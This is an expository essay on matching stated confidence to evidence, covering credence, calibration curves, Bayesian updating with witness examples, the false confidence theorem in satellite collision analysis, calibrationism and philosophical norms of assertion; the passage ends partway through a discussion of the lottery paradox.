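# Matching stated confidence to evidence, and detecting overconfidence from what people and AI systems say

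## What certainty, confidence and calibration mean

Confidence is how sure an agent is that something is true. People sometimes report their confidence with a number ("a 30 percent chance of rain"), but far more often with a word such as "probably" or "surely". Language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to a prompt, do the same. Listeners rely on these reports when they cannot check a claim themselves. The reports can mislead them if the agent is surer than its evidence allows, or if it sounds surer than it is. Philosophers, psychologists and weather forecasters have all worked on this problem, but they use some of the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

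### Two kinds of certainty

The word "certain" can describe a person or a proposition. Beddor's *New Work for Certainty* contrasts two sentences about a murder. "I'm certain that the butler did it" expresses psychological certainty, which is being completely convinced of something. It describes the speaker's state of mind, so it can be true even if the speaker has no good reason to suspect the butler. "It's certain that the butler did it" expresses epistemic certainty, which is having the strongest possible support for a belief. It describes the strength of the case against the butler.

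Either can occur without the other. The psychologist Ulric Neisser long remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio when an announcement of the attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted it, and rushing upstairs to tell his mother. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, the memory was so vivid that he never questioned it until he realized that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. He presumably knew all along when the baseball season ends, so his evidence as a whole never supported the conviction he felt. Neisser was not unusual. In studies of how people remember learning of the attacks of 11 September 2001, reviewed in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, people's confidence in their memories exceeded the memories' accuracy after eight months.

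People can have good grounds for an answer without feeling sure of it. In *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach, 2024), 77 women checked six parts of their bodies in front of a mirror, named the part they had checked last, and rated how certain they were of that answer. About half of them then made 48 more checks of the same body parts in seven and a half minutes, while the others examined a toy truck. Everyone then repeated the first test. About 95% of the answers were right, and the extra checking did not significantly affect accuracy. But certainty fell among the women who had made the extra checks, and did not fall significantly among the others. Earlier experiments in which people repeatedly checked virtual gas rings gave the same result.

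The experiment is not a pure case of epistemic certainty without psychological certainty, because 95% accuracy is good support but not the strongest possible. A pure case requires only that people can fail to notice how good their grounds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes how a belief can have the highest possible epistemic status while its holder, unaware of this, feels less than fully confident.

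Beddor connects the two kinds of certainty with a norm: a proposition is epistemically certain for someone exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it. This would explain why "It's certain that the butler did it, but I'm not certain he did" sounds so odd. Beddor also holds that epistemic certainty requires truth, since a detective who learns that someone framed the butler will take back "it's certain" rather than defend it as correct at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* treats whether epistemic certainty requires truth as an open question. Psychological certainty does not require truth, as Neisser's baseball game shows.

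Philosophers also disagree about how often anyone is certain of anything. Moon's *Certainty* sets out Peter Unger's 1975 argument that "certain" works like "flat". A flat surface has no bumps and a person who is certain has no doubts, so strictly speaking almost no surface is flat and almost no one is certain. Beddor replies that the standard depends on the context. A microscopic dent stops an antenna from counting as straight when engineers are building a satellite, but not when someone is repairing a television. If Beddor is right, a person can truthfully be "certain" that the shop is open without being ready to bet a house on it, which matters when trying to turn the word into a number.

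### Probable belief and credence

Most beliefs fall short of both kinds of certainty. One can reasonably believe that it will rain tomorrow without being certain. But the words "belief" and "disbelief" alone don't express how strongly someone believes something, or how that strength changes. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also that her car will stop when she presses the brake pedal. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. If she then reads about new difficulties with reactor design, she may still believe that fusion is viable, but less strongly.

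A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent is sure that the statement is false, at 1 sure that it is true, and at 0.5 the agent finds it as likely as not. Psychological certainty is a credence of 1. Ordinary belief lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, though Titelbaum notes that nobody has found an exact threshold at which it begins. Even a very high credence can rightly fall short of certainty. For example, someone who owns one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets should have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose.

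The traditional way to measure a credence is with a bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in a statement as the price they consider fair for a bet that pays one unit of money if the statement is true. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone ready to pay $0.80 for a bet that returns $1 if Berlin is the capital of Germany has a credence of 0.8 that it is. However, people do not always bet consistently, and the number may be more exact than the state of mind it describes. Titelbaum points out that he might be more confident that a party will lose an election than that it will win, without there being any fact about how much more confident he is. He still rejects the objection that people "don't have numbers in their heads", because molecules do not carry numbers either and thermometers are still useful.

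### Warranted, held and reported confidence

We can distinguish three levels of confidence in any claim. Warranted confidence is the level the agent's evidence supports, held confidence is the level the agent has, and reported confidence is the level the agent's words or numbers convey.

Suppose that a car will not start, and that a mechanic's records show a dead battery in seven out of ten cars with the same symptoms. With nothing else to go on, the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that the battery is dead. The mechanic leans a little further, to 0.8, and tells the owner, "I'm certain it's the battery." At face value that conveys 1.0. The mechanic is overconfident by 0.1, the amount by which held confidence exceeds warranted confidence. The mechanic also overclaims by 0.2, the amount by which reported confidence exceeds held confidence. The sum is the overstatement, the whole distance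 from the evidence to the words:

reported − warranted = (held − warranted) + (reported − held)

1.0 − 0.7 = (0.8 − 0.7) + (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

The two gaps can also cancel. A colleague might read the same records, which support a confidence of 0.7, and privately settle on 0.9 but modestly say "about 70 percent." The owner then hears the confidence the evidence supports, but only because the colleague made two errors of 0.2 in opposite directions.

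These definitions apply to whichever side of a question the agent favours. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3 has too little credence in rain but is still overconfident, because they are 0.9 sure of a dry day when they should be 0.7 sure. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, handles such cases the same way, by replacing the statement with its negation.

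The confidence people report can differ from the confidence they hold, and experimenters can produce that difference. Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, asked 28 people to judge whether a field of dots was moving left or right. After each judgement, participants learned which of four partners they had for that trial, then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. Whichever of the two reported higher confidence decided the answer for both. The partners were simulated, and all were as accurate as the participant but differed in how confident they sounded. Under that rule, participants did best by matching their partner's usual level of confidence. For the same strength of motion in the dots, they reported more confidence with a confident partner and less with an unconfident one. They learned the partner's identity too late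 for it to alter what they had seen, so it most likely changed what they reported rather than the confidence they held.

Nobody in that game was cheating, since the rules rewarded the adjustment. Overclaiming here means a gap between two numbers, and dishonesty is only one possible cause.

### What an outsider can observe

The car owner can't easily tell any of this. The three mechanics below have the same records and use the same words with the customer.

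| Mechanic | Warranted | Held | Reported | Overconfidence | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

B judges the odds correctly but exaggerates them, while C misjudges the odds and reports them sincerely. The owner hears "I'm certain it's the battery" from all three mechanics and later finds out whether the battery was dead. An outsider usually has only these two facts, what was said and whether it was true, and they are the same for A, B and C.

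An observer has to infer the other two levels. Held confidence can be estimated from behaviour, for instance by offering the mechanic a bet. In many experiments, researchers treat the reported number as the held one, which is reasonable when subjects have no motive to distort their answers, though any report contains some random error. Warranted confidence is harder to estimate. Dorst observes that researchers do not know how confident it would be rational for a subject to be, partly because they do not know what evidence the subject has. In practice, they use the proportion of the subject's statements that are true as a proxy. Dorst's paper examines how far that proxy can be trusted.

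Some would say that there is no right level of confidence to infer. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) starts from the subjective view of probability, in which a probability expresses a purely internal state and has no "correct" counterpart in the world. Dorst answers that anyone who accepts that people are sometimes more confident than they should be has already accepted that there is a level of confidence they should have had. That seems right, though it doesn't make that level easier to find. Both sides can at least agree that we can check whether the statements were true.

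### Calibration and the calibration curve

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements given those probabilities are true. An agent is well calibrated if, over the long run, 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, 90% of those it gives 0.9 are true, and so on. Calibration is a property of a record of many statements, not of a single statement. It is also a property of an individual, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that pooling many people's answers, which researchers often do to get enough data, can hide differences between them.

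To draw a calibration curve, a researcher first collects many answers with stated probabilities, on questions whose correct answers are known or soon will be. The researcher then sorts the answers into groups by stated probability, such as 0.60 to 0.69, and calculates the proportion of true answers in each group. Finally, the researcher plots each group as a point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the proportion true on the vertical axis. For questions with two options ("Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?"), where the subject picks the likelier answer and then says how likely it is to be right, the horizontal axis starts at 0.5.

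Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In an invented record of 150 answers, an agent gives 50 at each of three confidence levels. At 0.6, 30 answers are true, or 60%, so that point is on the diagonal. At 0.8, 35 are true, or 70%, which is 10 percentage points below the diagonal. At 1.0, 42 are true, or 84%, which is 16 below. The agent is well calibrated at 0.6 but overconfident at the two higher levels, so its confidence there needs to be adjusted down. A curve above the diagonal would mean that the agent is right more often than it expects to be.

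Lichtenstein and colleagues call a curve below the diagonal "overconfidence" and one above it "underconfidence". This sense of "overconfidence" is wider than the one defined earlier, because a low curve shows only that stated confidence exceeded accuracy. Overconfidence in the narrow sense can cause that, but so can overclaiming or bad luck. Dorst calls the observed pattern "over-calibrated" and keeps "overconfident" for being more confident than the evidence warrants.

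A good calibration curve does not by itself show that forecasts are useful. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* points out that a weather forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day would be well calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a daily forecast of 30% is right in the long run but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the statements that turn out true. Measures of a record's quality have to take account of both calibration and discrimination. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) recommends calibration as a benchmark for training people in judgement, but acknowledges that it does not guarantee good decisions.

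### What one wrong answer shows

Because calibration concerns the long run, a single miss usually carries little information. If someone gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that does not in itself invalidate the assessment, as Lichtenstein and colleagues say. Even a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong on three in ten such statements. If a worse agent is wrong on half of them, a single miss is only about 1.7 times as likely from the worse agent as from the calibrated one. Ten misses in a row, on unrelated questions, are about 165 times as likely. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' example, a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, which is enough to show that the judge is badly calibrated.

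A calibrated agent is never wrong when it states 100 percent confidence, so one false statement at that level shows that its record is not perfectly calibrated, and later correct statements cannot change that. One false statement at 99 percent would not show this, because a calibrated agent is wrong about once in a hundred statements at that level. The false statement at 100 percent does not show how far the stated confidence exceeded what the evidence supported, since the evidence may have supported 99.9 percent and the speaker may have rounded up. It also does not show whether the speaker was overconfident or overclaimed.

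Considerations like these motivate what the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, which says that no possible event should get a probability of 0, and so nothing that could be false should get a probability of 1. Dawid notes that the rule has exceptions. A dart has zero chance of hitting any exactly specified point on a board, yet it lands somewhere. This exception requires a continuum of possible outcomes, so it doesn't apply when a mechanic is asked a question about a battery that has only two possible answers.

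## How confident the evidence entitles one to be

A mechanic whose records show dead batteries in seven of ten similar cars can use that proportion to decide how confident to be. Most evidence, such as a witness's account, a sensor reading or a half-remembered article, doesn't come with a number for how strongly it supports a conclusion, so whoever relies on it has to work that out. Philosophers stated a general rule for doing this long before they agreed on how to calculate with it.

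John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that people should weigh the grounds of probability for and against a proposition, then accept or reject it with a firmness proportioned to the balance. He called this acceptance "assent" and thought it came in degrees, from full assurance down to conjecture and doubt. He called overconfidence, or believing more firmly than the proofs warrant, a "surplusage of assurance", and thought it must come from something other than love of truth.

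David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He suggested counting the experiences on each side and subtracting the smaller number from the larger. He thought that a hundred experiences on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one give strong assurance.

### Whether assent has degrees

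The theologian John Henry Newman thought nobody could follow Locke's rule, because assent has no degrees to adjust. In *Assent considered as Unconditional*, chapter 6 of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), he wrote that there is "no medium between assenting and not assenting". He thought only inference, by which he meant seeing that there are reasons for a conclusion, varies in degree.

Newman's evidence was that people's assent does not always match their inferences. People keep beliefs after forgetting the reasons for them, and lose beliefs while the reasons seem as strong as ever. They admit that an argument is good without becoming any more inclined to believe its conclusion. A mathematician who has checked every step of a long proof may still withhold assent until colleagues confirm it. Newman would say that someone who thinks rain is likely assents completely to the proposition that rain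 is probable, rather than partially to the proposition that it will rain.

Newman also argued that Locke contradicted himself. Locke had allowed that some propositions "border so near upon certainty" that we have no doubt about them and assent as firmly as if someone had demonstrated them. But if they only border on certainty, complete assent exceeds the evidence, which is what Locke condemned. Newman thought the complete assent was right and Locke's rule against it was wrong. Nobody can prove that Great Britain is an island the way Euclid proves a theorem, yet everyone is certain of it, including the philosophers who recommend keeping some doubt.

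The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price defended Locke in *Degrees of Assent*, one of his Gifford Lectures. He conceded that Newman had found "an important inconsistency" and could say little to excuse it. Price held that we may often act as resolutely as if a proposition were proved, since hesitation can do harm, but that nobody has a right to be completely sure when the evidence falls short of certainty. He therefore kept the rule but gave up Locke's exception to it.

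Price thought a defender of Locke had to show that assent has degrees, because if it had none, nobody could obey a rule about its degree. He thought it unfair to dismiss Newman's psychological facts by saying that people break all sorts of rules without refuting them. He argued that confidence and doubt are the same state described from opposite ends. Someone who is fairly confident that tomorrow will be fine also has some doubt about it, and may fill the car with petrol and look for the field-glasses while knowing that the outing may not happen. This partial reliance is what Locke meant by assent. Without it, a person with good but inconclusive evidence could only suspend judgement or believe without reserve, and believing without reserve would be unreasonable.

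Price seems right about this, and the dispute is partly over a word. *Newman the Fallibilist* (Gage and Aquino, 2023) cites R. A. Naulty's earlier argument that the dispute is merely verbal, since Locke and Newman both need an all-or-nothing state and a graded one. Moving the degrees into the proposition does not remove the problem, because a person who assents fully to "rain is 70 percent likely" can still have the wrong percentage.

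Aquino and Gage (2022), in *Newman and Locke on the Epistemic Scope of Certitude*, read Newman's remaining objection as a claim about how much merely probable evidence can justify. On their reading, he agreed that assurance should not exceed what the proofs warrant, but held that many probabilities together can justify certainty. He compared them to a cable, whose strands are weak individually but together hold as well as an iron bar.

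### Bayes' theorem

The modern version of Locke's rule is Bayes' theorem, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4:1. The theorem then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

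The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the statement is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the statement is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and gives no reason to change one's confidence in the statement.

Suppose a car has crossed a junction, and we want to know whether the light was red or green. Before anyone speaks, the odds on red are even, or 1:1. A witness who is right 80% of the time, whichever colour the light is, says it was red. The chance of the witness saying this is 0.8 if the light was red and 0.2 if it was green. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds on red become 4:1, which makes the appropriate credence in red 0.8.

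If a second witness, equally reliable, saw the light independently and also says red, the odds rise to 16:1, a credence of about 0.94. If the second witness never looked and just repeats the first, they would say "red" whatever colour the light had been, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4:1, a credence of 0.8. If the second witness copies the first half the time and looks independently the other half, the chance of a second "red" is 0.9 if the light was red and 0.6 if it was green. The ratio is then 1.5 and the odds become 6:1. Someone who treats a purely copied report as independent and settles on 0.94 is overconfident by 0.14, even if they multiplied correctly.

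When independent witnesses contradict each other, each "red" multiplies the odds of red by 4 and each "green" divides them by 4. Ten witnesses for red and eight for green therefore leave the odds at 16:1, the same as two unopposed witnesses for red. Hume's advice to subtract the opposing evidence is right for evidence of this kind.

### What deserves a probability of 1

Independent pieces of evidence, like the strands of Newman's cable, can together justify very high confidence. Ten independent witnesses who agree bring the odds to 4^10:1, or 1,048,576:1. But a probability of 1 requires infinite odds, which no finite number of such witnesses can produce. Nor can any finite body of evidence that had some chance of turning up even if the statement were false.

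On a strict view, then, only logical truths deserve a probability of 1. "Either the light was red or it was not" is true whatever any witness says, so under the laws of probability it has a probability of 1 before any evidence is considered. Everything else could be false, so under Cromwell's rule its probability should stay below 1. The philosopher Trent Dougherty, whom Gage and Aquino quote, defines fallibilism as the view that we cannot be certain of anything in this sense. The more common definition is weaker: people can know things on evidence that does not guarantee their truth. Even logic is less certain than it seems, because anyone who follows a long proof relies on memory, which can be wrong.

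The case for a more generous policy starts from Bayesians' own practice. To work out the odds on red, the reasoner takes it as given that the witness said "red". This gives "the witness said 'red'" a probability of 1, even though it is not a logical truth and the reasoner might have misheard. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), justifies the practice by identifying a person's evidence with what the person knows. Any statement has a probability of 1 given itself, so whatever someone knows has a probability of 1 on that person's evidence. Williamson's view would also help explain why "I know it was red, but it might have been green" sounds like a contradiction.

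One problem with the generous policy is that a credence of 1, taken at face value, would make it reasonable to stake one's life on any known fact for a penny. Another is that a credence of 1 is hard to undo. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, the new credence in a statement should equal the old credence in it given the evidence just learned. Topey (2022) notes in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* that nobody who follows this rule can stop being certain of anything, though a person who was certain that it was 12:30 should stop being certain of it as time passes. Williamson answers that people can lose knowledge, and that the probability of what they knew can then fall below 1. Neither view justifies a credence of 1 based only on the word of one witness who is wrong one time in five.

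### The balance of evidence and the amount of it

Ten witnesses against eight and two against none both give 16:1, but the first case has much more evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence its weight in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight.

Two equal credences can differ in how easily new evidence moves them, depending on the weight of the evidence behind each. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely should have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for an untossed coin of unknown bias and for a coin that has landed heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the credence in another head should rise to 0.8 for the first coin but only to about 0.501 for the second.

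*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a more serious case, the way satellite operators calculate the chance that two objects in orbit will collide. Tracking data give an estimate of the distance between the objects at their closest approach, with a spread of uncertainty around it. The probability of collision is the share of that spread that falls within the combined radius of the two objects. When the estimate is a near miss, some added uncertainty makes a collision look more likely. Past a certain point, worse data make it look less likely, because the probability is spread so widely that hardly any of it falls in the small region where the objects would touch.

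The effect is large. If the best estimate is a direct hit, and the uncertainty is the same in every direction, the computed probability of collision is

1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

where R is the combined radius and S is the uncertainty (the standard deviation) in the distance. This is the highest value the method can produce for a given S. When S equals R it is 39%, but when S is ten times R it is only 0.5%, so the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe even if they are about to collide. Such ratios are normal, because satellites are a few metres across and the uncertainties usually run to hundreds of metres.

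Setting a low alarm threshold only partly helps. A NASA team treats any computed probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R and 65% when S is twenty times R. When S is more than about 34 times R, it catches none, because the formula can no longer produce a probability above 0.044%.

The false confidence theorem generalises the problem. For the usual kinds of continuous probability distribution, any level of belief below 1, such as 0.99, and any frequency below 100%, there is some false proposition to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often. To prove this, one draws a region around the true value so small that it will almost never receive more than 1% of the probability. The proposition that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it will almost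 always receive at least 99%. More data do not remove the problem, because one can always draw a smaller region.

Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the law that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. When the data are poor, an analyst has little reason to believe there will be a collision, and additivity turns this into strong belief that there won't be one. They conclude that probability is the wrong tool for uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than from real randomness. A faulty thruster that pushed the satellite about at random really would make a collision less likely, but a blurrier radar image does not reduce the risk. They recommend moving the satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, which caps the collision rate at a chosen level.

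Bayesians can accept the theorem without accepting this conclusion. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online post, defends the result, but critics in the discussion that follows reply that space is vast and satellites are small, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should expect them to miss each other. One critic adds that if a sensor goes bad while two satellites seem to be converging, the operator does not become more confident of safety, because the earlier readings still count. Another points out that avoiding every overlap would require many needless manoeuvres.

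Both sides are relying on a correct proportion. An analyst who computes 99.5% safety can be perfectly calibrated, because 99.5% of the encounters given that number may well pass safely. But when tracking is this poor, the analyst will also have computed at least 99.5% safety for every encounter that ends in a collision. The number can therefore be the credence that the evidence supports and still be a bad reason to stop tracking. An operator who hears "99.5 percent safe" needs to know whether it comes from a precise measurement of a miss or from hardly any measurement.

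### One's own record as evidence

Philosophers call evidence about the reasoner, rather than the subject, higher-order evidence. Newman's mathematician takes such evidence into account by waiting for colleagues to confirm a proof. Calibration records are also higher-order evidence. If someone finds that only 75% of the answers they gave with 90% confidence were right, should they say 75% the next time they feel 90% sure?

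We trust a thermometer only as far as we think it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a family of views on which people should treat their own beliefs the same way, as instrument readings. Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) calls the general position calibrationism. On this view, a person's credence in a judgement should equal their expected reliability, which is how likely they should think the judgement is to be correct.

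In the standard example, a pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control warns that pilots at that altitude risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and get such calculations right only half the time. Most people feel that the pilot's confidence should drop to 0.5, even if the calculation was correct. An overconfident pilot might answer, "I worked it out, there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times I got it right." To block this reply, calibrationists require the pilot to estimate reliability without relying on the reasoning in question.

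How much a track record should change someone's confidence depends on how much evidence it contains. Suppose a person starts out thinking it equally likely that their "90 percent" answers are right 90% of the time and that they are right 75% of the time. Getting three out of four right is only 1.4 times as likely if the lower figure is correct, so their expected reliability falls only from 82.5% to about 81%. Getting 15 out of 20 right is 6.3 times as likely, which lowers it to 77%. After 150 out of 200, it is almost exactly 75%.

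Not everyone accepts that such evidence should change a first-order belief at all. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye describes a detective who learns that a drug has made their judgements about murder cases no better than coin-flips. The drug has no bearing on whose fingerprints were on the knife, so the old evidence seems to support the same conclusion as before. But it also seems incoherent to believe the conclusion while believing that one reached it in effect by a coin-flip. Topey describes a similar apparent conflict between calibration and conditionalization. At home on Sunday, the pilot can see that certain fuel readings would mean enough fuel, whether or not hypoxia sets in on Monday, so it seems that the pilot should stay confident on Monday. Topey argues that this does not follow, because the pilot's beliefs about what time it is now have changed, and that a suitable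 Bayesian rule allows the pilot to calibrate.

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, raises a problem about disagreement. If I treat your convictions and mine like thermometer readings, I cannot reasonably trust mine over yours unless I already had reason to think myself more reliable. In the traffic light example, if one witness who is right 80% of the time says red and another equally reliable witness says green, the odds are even, even if I am one of them. Applying this reasoning to politics or philosophy would leave people with few firm opinions. White offers probabilistic reasons to think the problem may be less serious than it seems.

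Schoenfield objects that calibrationism makes rationality too easy to achieve. She imagines having an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins in the morning after coffee. One such morning, she sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and judges that the next toss will be tails. Under calibrationism, she should be highly confident in this because her record is good, but the belief is plainly irrational. She cannot cite her bad reasoning as grounds for lowering her expected reliability, since the pilot was not allowed to cite good reasoning as grounds for raising it.

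Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, defend a version that avoids this result. They hold that one should assign the calibrated credence to whichever conclusion the original evidence really favours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Anton reasoned well and Ana reasoned badly, so both should be 0.6 confident in Anton's conclusion. But Ana has no way to discover this, since the evidence seems to her to point the other way. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that almost all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think, which casts doubt on how special any of these cases are.

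Isaacs (2021) raises a different objection in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, arguing that the view relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of considering how reliable a test is but not how common the thing it tests for is. Suppose that 95% of flights with this much fuel at take-off reach Hawaii. The odds of reaching Hawaii are then 19:1 before the pilot does any calculation. If the calculation is no better than a coin-flip, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 19:1. The pilot should be 0.95 confident, and a confidence of 0.5, which matches the calculation's reliability, would be far too low.

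The charge has less force against the person with the 75% record. The pilot's 50% is how often calculations come out right overall, while the 75% is how often statements came true when this person was 90% sure of them, so it already reflects how common true statements were among the questions asked. The 75% no longer applies when the questions change. Suppose a doctor builds up this record in a clinic where half the patients have the disease. There, a feeling of "90 percent sure" shifts the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. If the doctor moves to a screening programme where one patient in a hundred has the disease, and the feeling carries the same information, it shifts the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a credence of about 0.03.

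A person who is right 75% of the time when 90% sure should usually lower their confidence, provided that the record is long and the new question resembles the old ones. Schoenfield's objection is compatible with this advice but shows that following it is not enough, because adjusting a confidence level does not improve the reasoning that produced it.

### Where rational people may differ

Two people with different evidence can reasonably disagree. As Price stresses, the evidence that counts is the evidence the believer has at the time. It is harder to say whether two people with the same evidence can reasonably have different credences.

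Bayes' theorem allows this because it does not supply the starting odds. Suppose one person begins with odds of 1:4 that the light was red, perhaps from knowing the junction, and another begins with 4:1. After one 80% witness says red, the first is at 1:1 and the second at 16:1. Both have updated correctly, but the first now thinks red is 50% likely and the second 94%. If instead ten such witnesses independently say red, the odds become 262,144:1 and 4,194,304:1, and both people are nearly certain. With enough evidence, starting points matter little unless someone began with a probability of 0 or 1, which no evidence of this kind can shift.

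More evidence does not always bring people closer to agreement, though. Suppose one person thinks a witness is right 80% of the time and another thinks the witness lies 80% of the time. If both start at even odds on red, hearing the witness say "red" moves the first to 4:1 and the second to 1:4. Every further statement from that witness drives them further apart, unless something else shows which of them is right about the witness.

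Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence always supports exactly one attitude to a proposition, which would mean that at least one of the two people started in the wrong place. Ye notes that this claim, the Uniqueness Thesis, is controversial. If it is false, the same evidence can sometimes warrant any of a range of confidence levels. To show that someone is overconfident on such a question, a critic who arrives at a lower number must also show that the person misjudged the strength of the evidence or that no reasonable starting point leads to the number they gave.

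## What a speaker commits to by asserting, hedging or claiming certainty

A mechanic who is 80% sure that a car's battery is dead can tell the owner in several ways. "There's an 80% chance it's the battery" gives the number. "It's probably the battery" and "I think it's the battery" contain hedges, words or phrases that weaken an assertion. "It's the battery" is a flat assertion, with no mention of confidence. "I'm certain it's the battery" overstates the mechanic's confidence. The owner hears only one of these sentences and has to judge from it how sure the mechanic is.

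Listeners interpret a hedge partly by comparing it with what the speaker could have said instead. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) explain in *Assertion is Weak* that when someone says "I think the bank is open" rather than "I know the bank is open", listeners infer that the speaker doesn't know. They don't infer this from "The bank is open", so an unsure speaker should not say that to someone who really needs to deposit a cheque.

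It is harder to say how much confidence the flat sentence conveys. Philosophers approach this by asking what entitles a speaker to assert something flatly. If everyone expects assertions to meet some standard, a speaker who asserts something conveys that the assertion meets it.

### Four rules for flat assertion

Timothy Williamson argues that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for this rule, much of it from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair reply to an assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. A speaker who answers "Well, I think so" is backing down from the assertion. Critics usually object that the rule is too strong, because someone who has excellent evidence but turns out to be wrong through bad luck seems to have done nothing improper. Williamson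 replies that such a speaker broke the rule but has a good excuse, because they reasonably believed that they knew. Critics answer that this merely adds to the senses in which an assertion can be proper.

Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, and Beddor defend a stricter rule, that people may assert only what is certain. They point out that "It's raining, but it's not certain that it's raining" sounds wrong. The knowledge rule does not explain this if people can know things without being certain of them, and Beddor thinks they can. A pupil who hesitates over every question in an oral exam in history, but gets them all right, seems to have known the answers without being certain.

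One objection to a certainty rule for assertion is that it would leave people with very little to say. Beddor replies that they can still hedge, and that people often say "I'm not certain" when they decline to say when the bus is coming. Beddor and Vollet (2020) also let the standard for certainty vary with the context, so that everyday talk requires only everyday certainty. Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that this is enough. Someone who says that her car is around the corner can stand by that claim while admitting that she is not absolutely certain of it, but not while admitting that she doesn't believe it.

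Other philosophers require only that the statement be reasonable to believe. Jennifer Lackey argues for this with cases such as a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but who recognises how strong the evidence is and teaches evolution to her class. She doesn't believe the theory, so she doesn't know that it is true, yet her assertions seem proper. The rule's main difficulty is that it permits some assertions that sound wrong, including the two discussed below, so its defenders have to explain the oddity another way.

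Mandelkern and Dorst propose the weakest rule of the four. They hold that a speaker should say the strongest thing they believe about the question at hand, and that a belief can be little more than a best guess. In their main example, John is bringing takeaway for dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance it will be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam can answer "He'll bring Indian." Similarly, if 98 people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and each has an independent 1% chance of not turning up, "Ninety-eight" is a good answer to the question of how many guests to expect, even though there is only a 37% chance that all of them will come.

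On this view, speakers balance accuracy against informativeness. Liam could be sure of being right by saying that John will bring something to eat, but nobody would learn anything from it. Mandelkern and Dorst also note that people ask for flat assertions by asking "What do you think?" and seldom by asking "What are you certain of?" This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an answer can be stronger than the question requires. For example, someone asked what they think happened in a match may have watched it and so know what happened.

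### The lottery ticket and the rain

If you hold one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with a single winner, the chance that your ticket will lose is 0.99999995. DeRose (1996) observes that before the draw you can say "It's probably a loser", or even "It's quite certain that it's a loser", but you seem to be in no position to say simply "It's a loser". Yet people say "My car is in the driveway" without hesitation, even though thieves take far more than one car in 20 million.

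The knowledge rule explains this if, as many philosophers believe, nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket will lose. The certainty rule also forbids the assertion if it isn't certain that the ticket will lose, but DeRose's observation poses a problem for it, because if "It's quite certain that it's a loser" is true, the rule should also allow "It's a loser". A defender of the rule would have to say that "quite certain" here means only "nearly certain".

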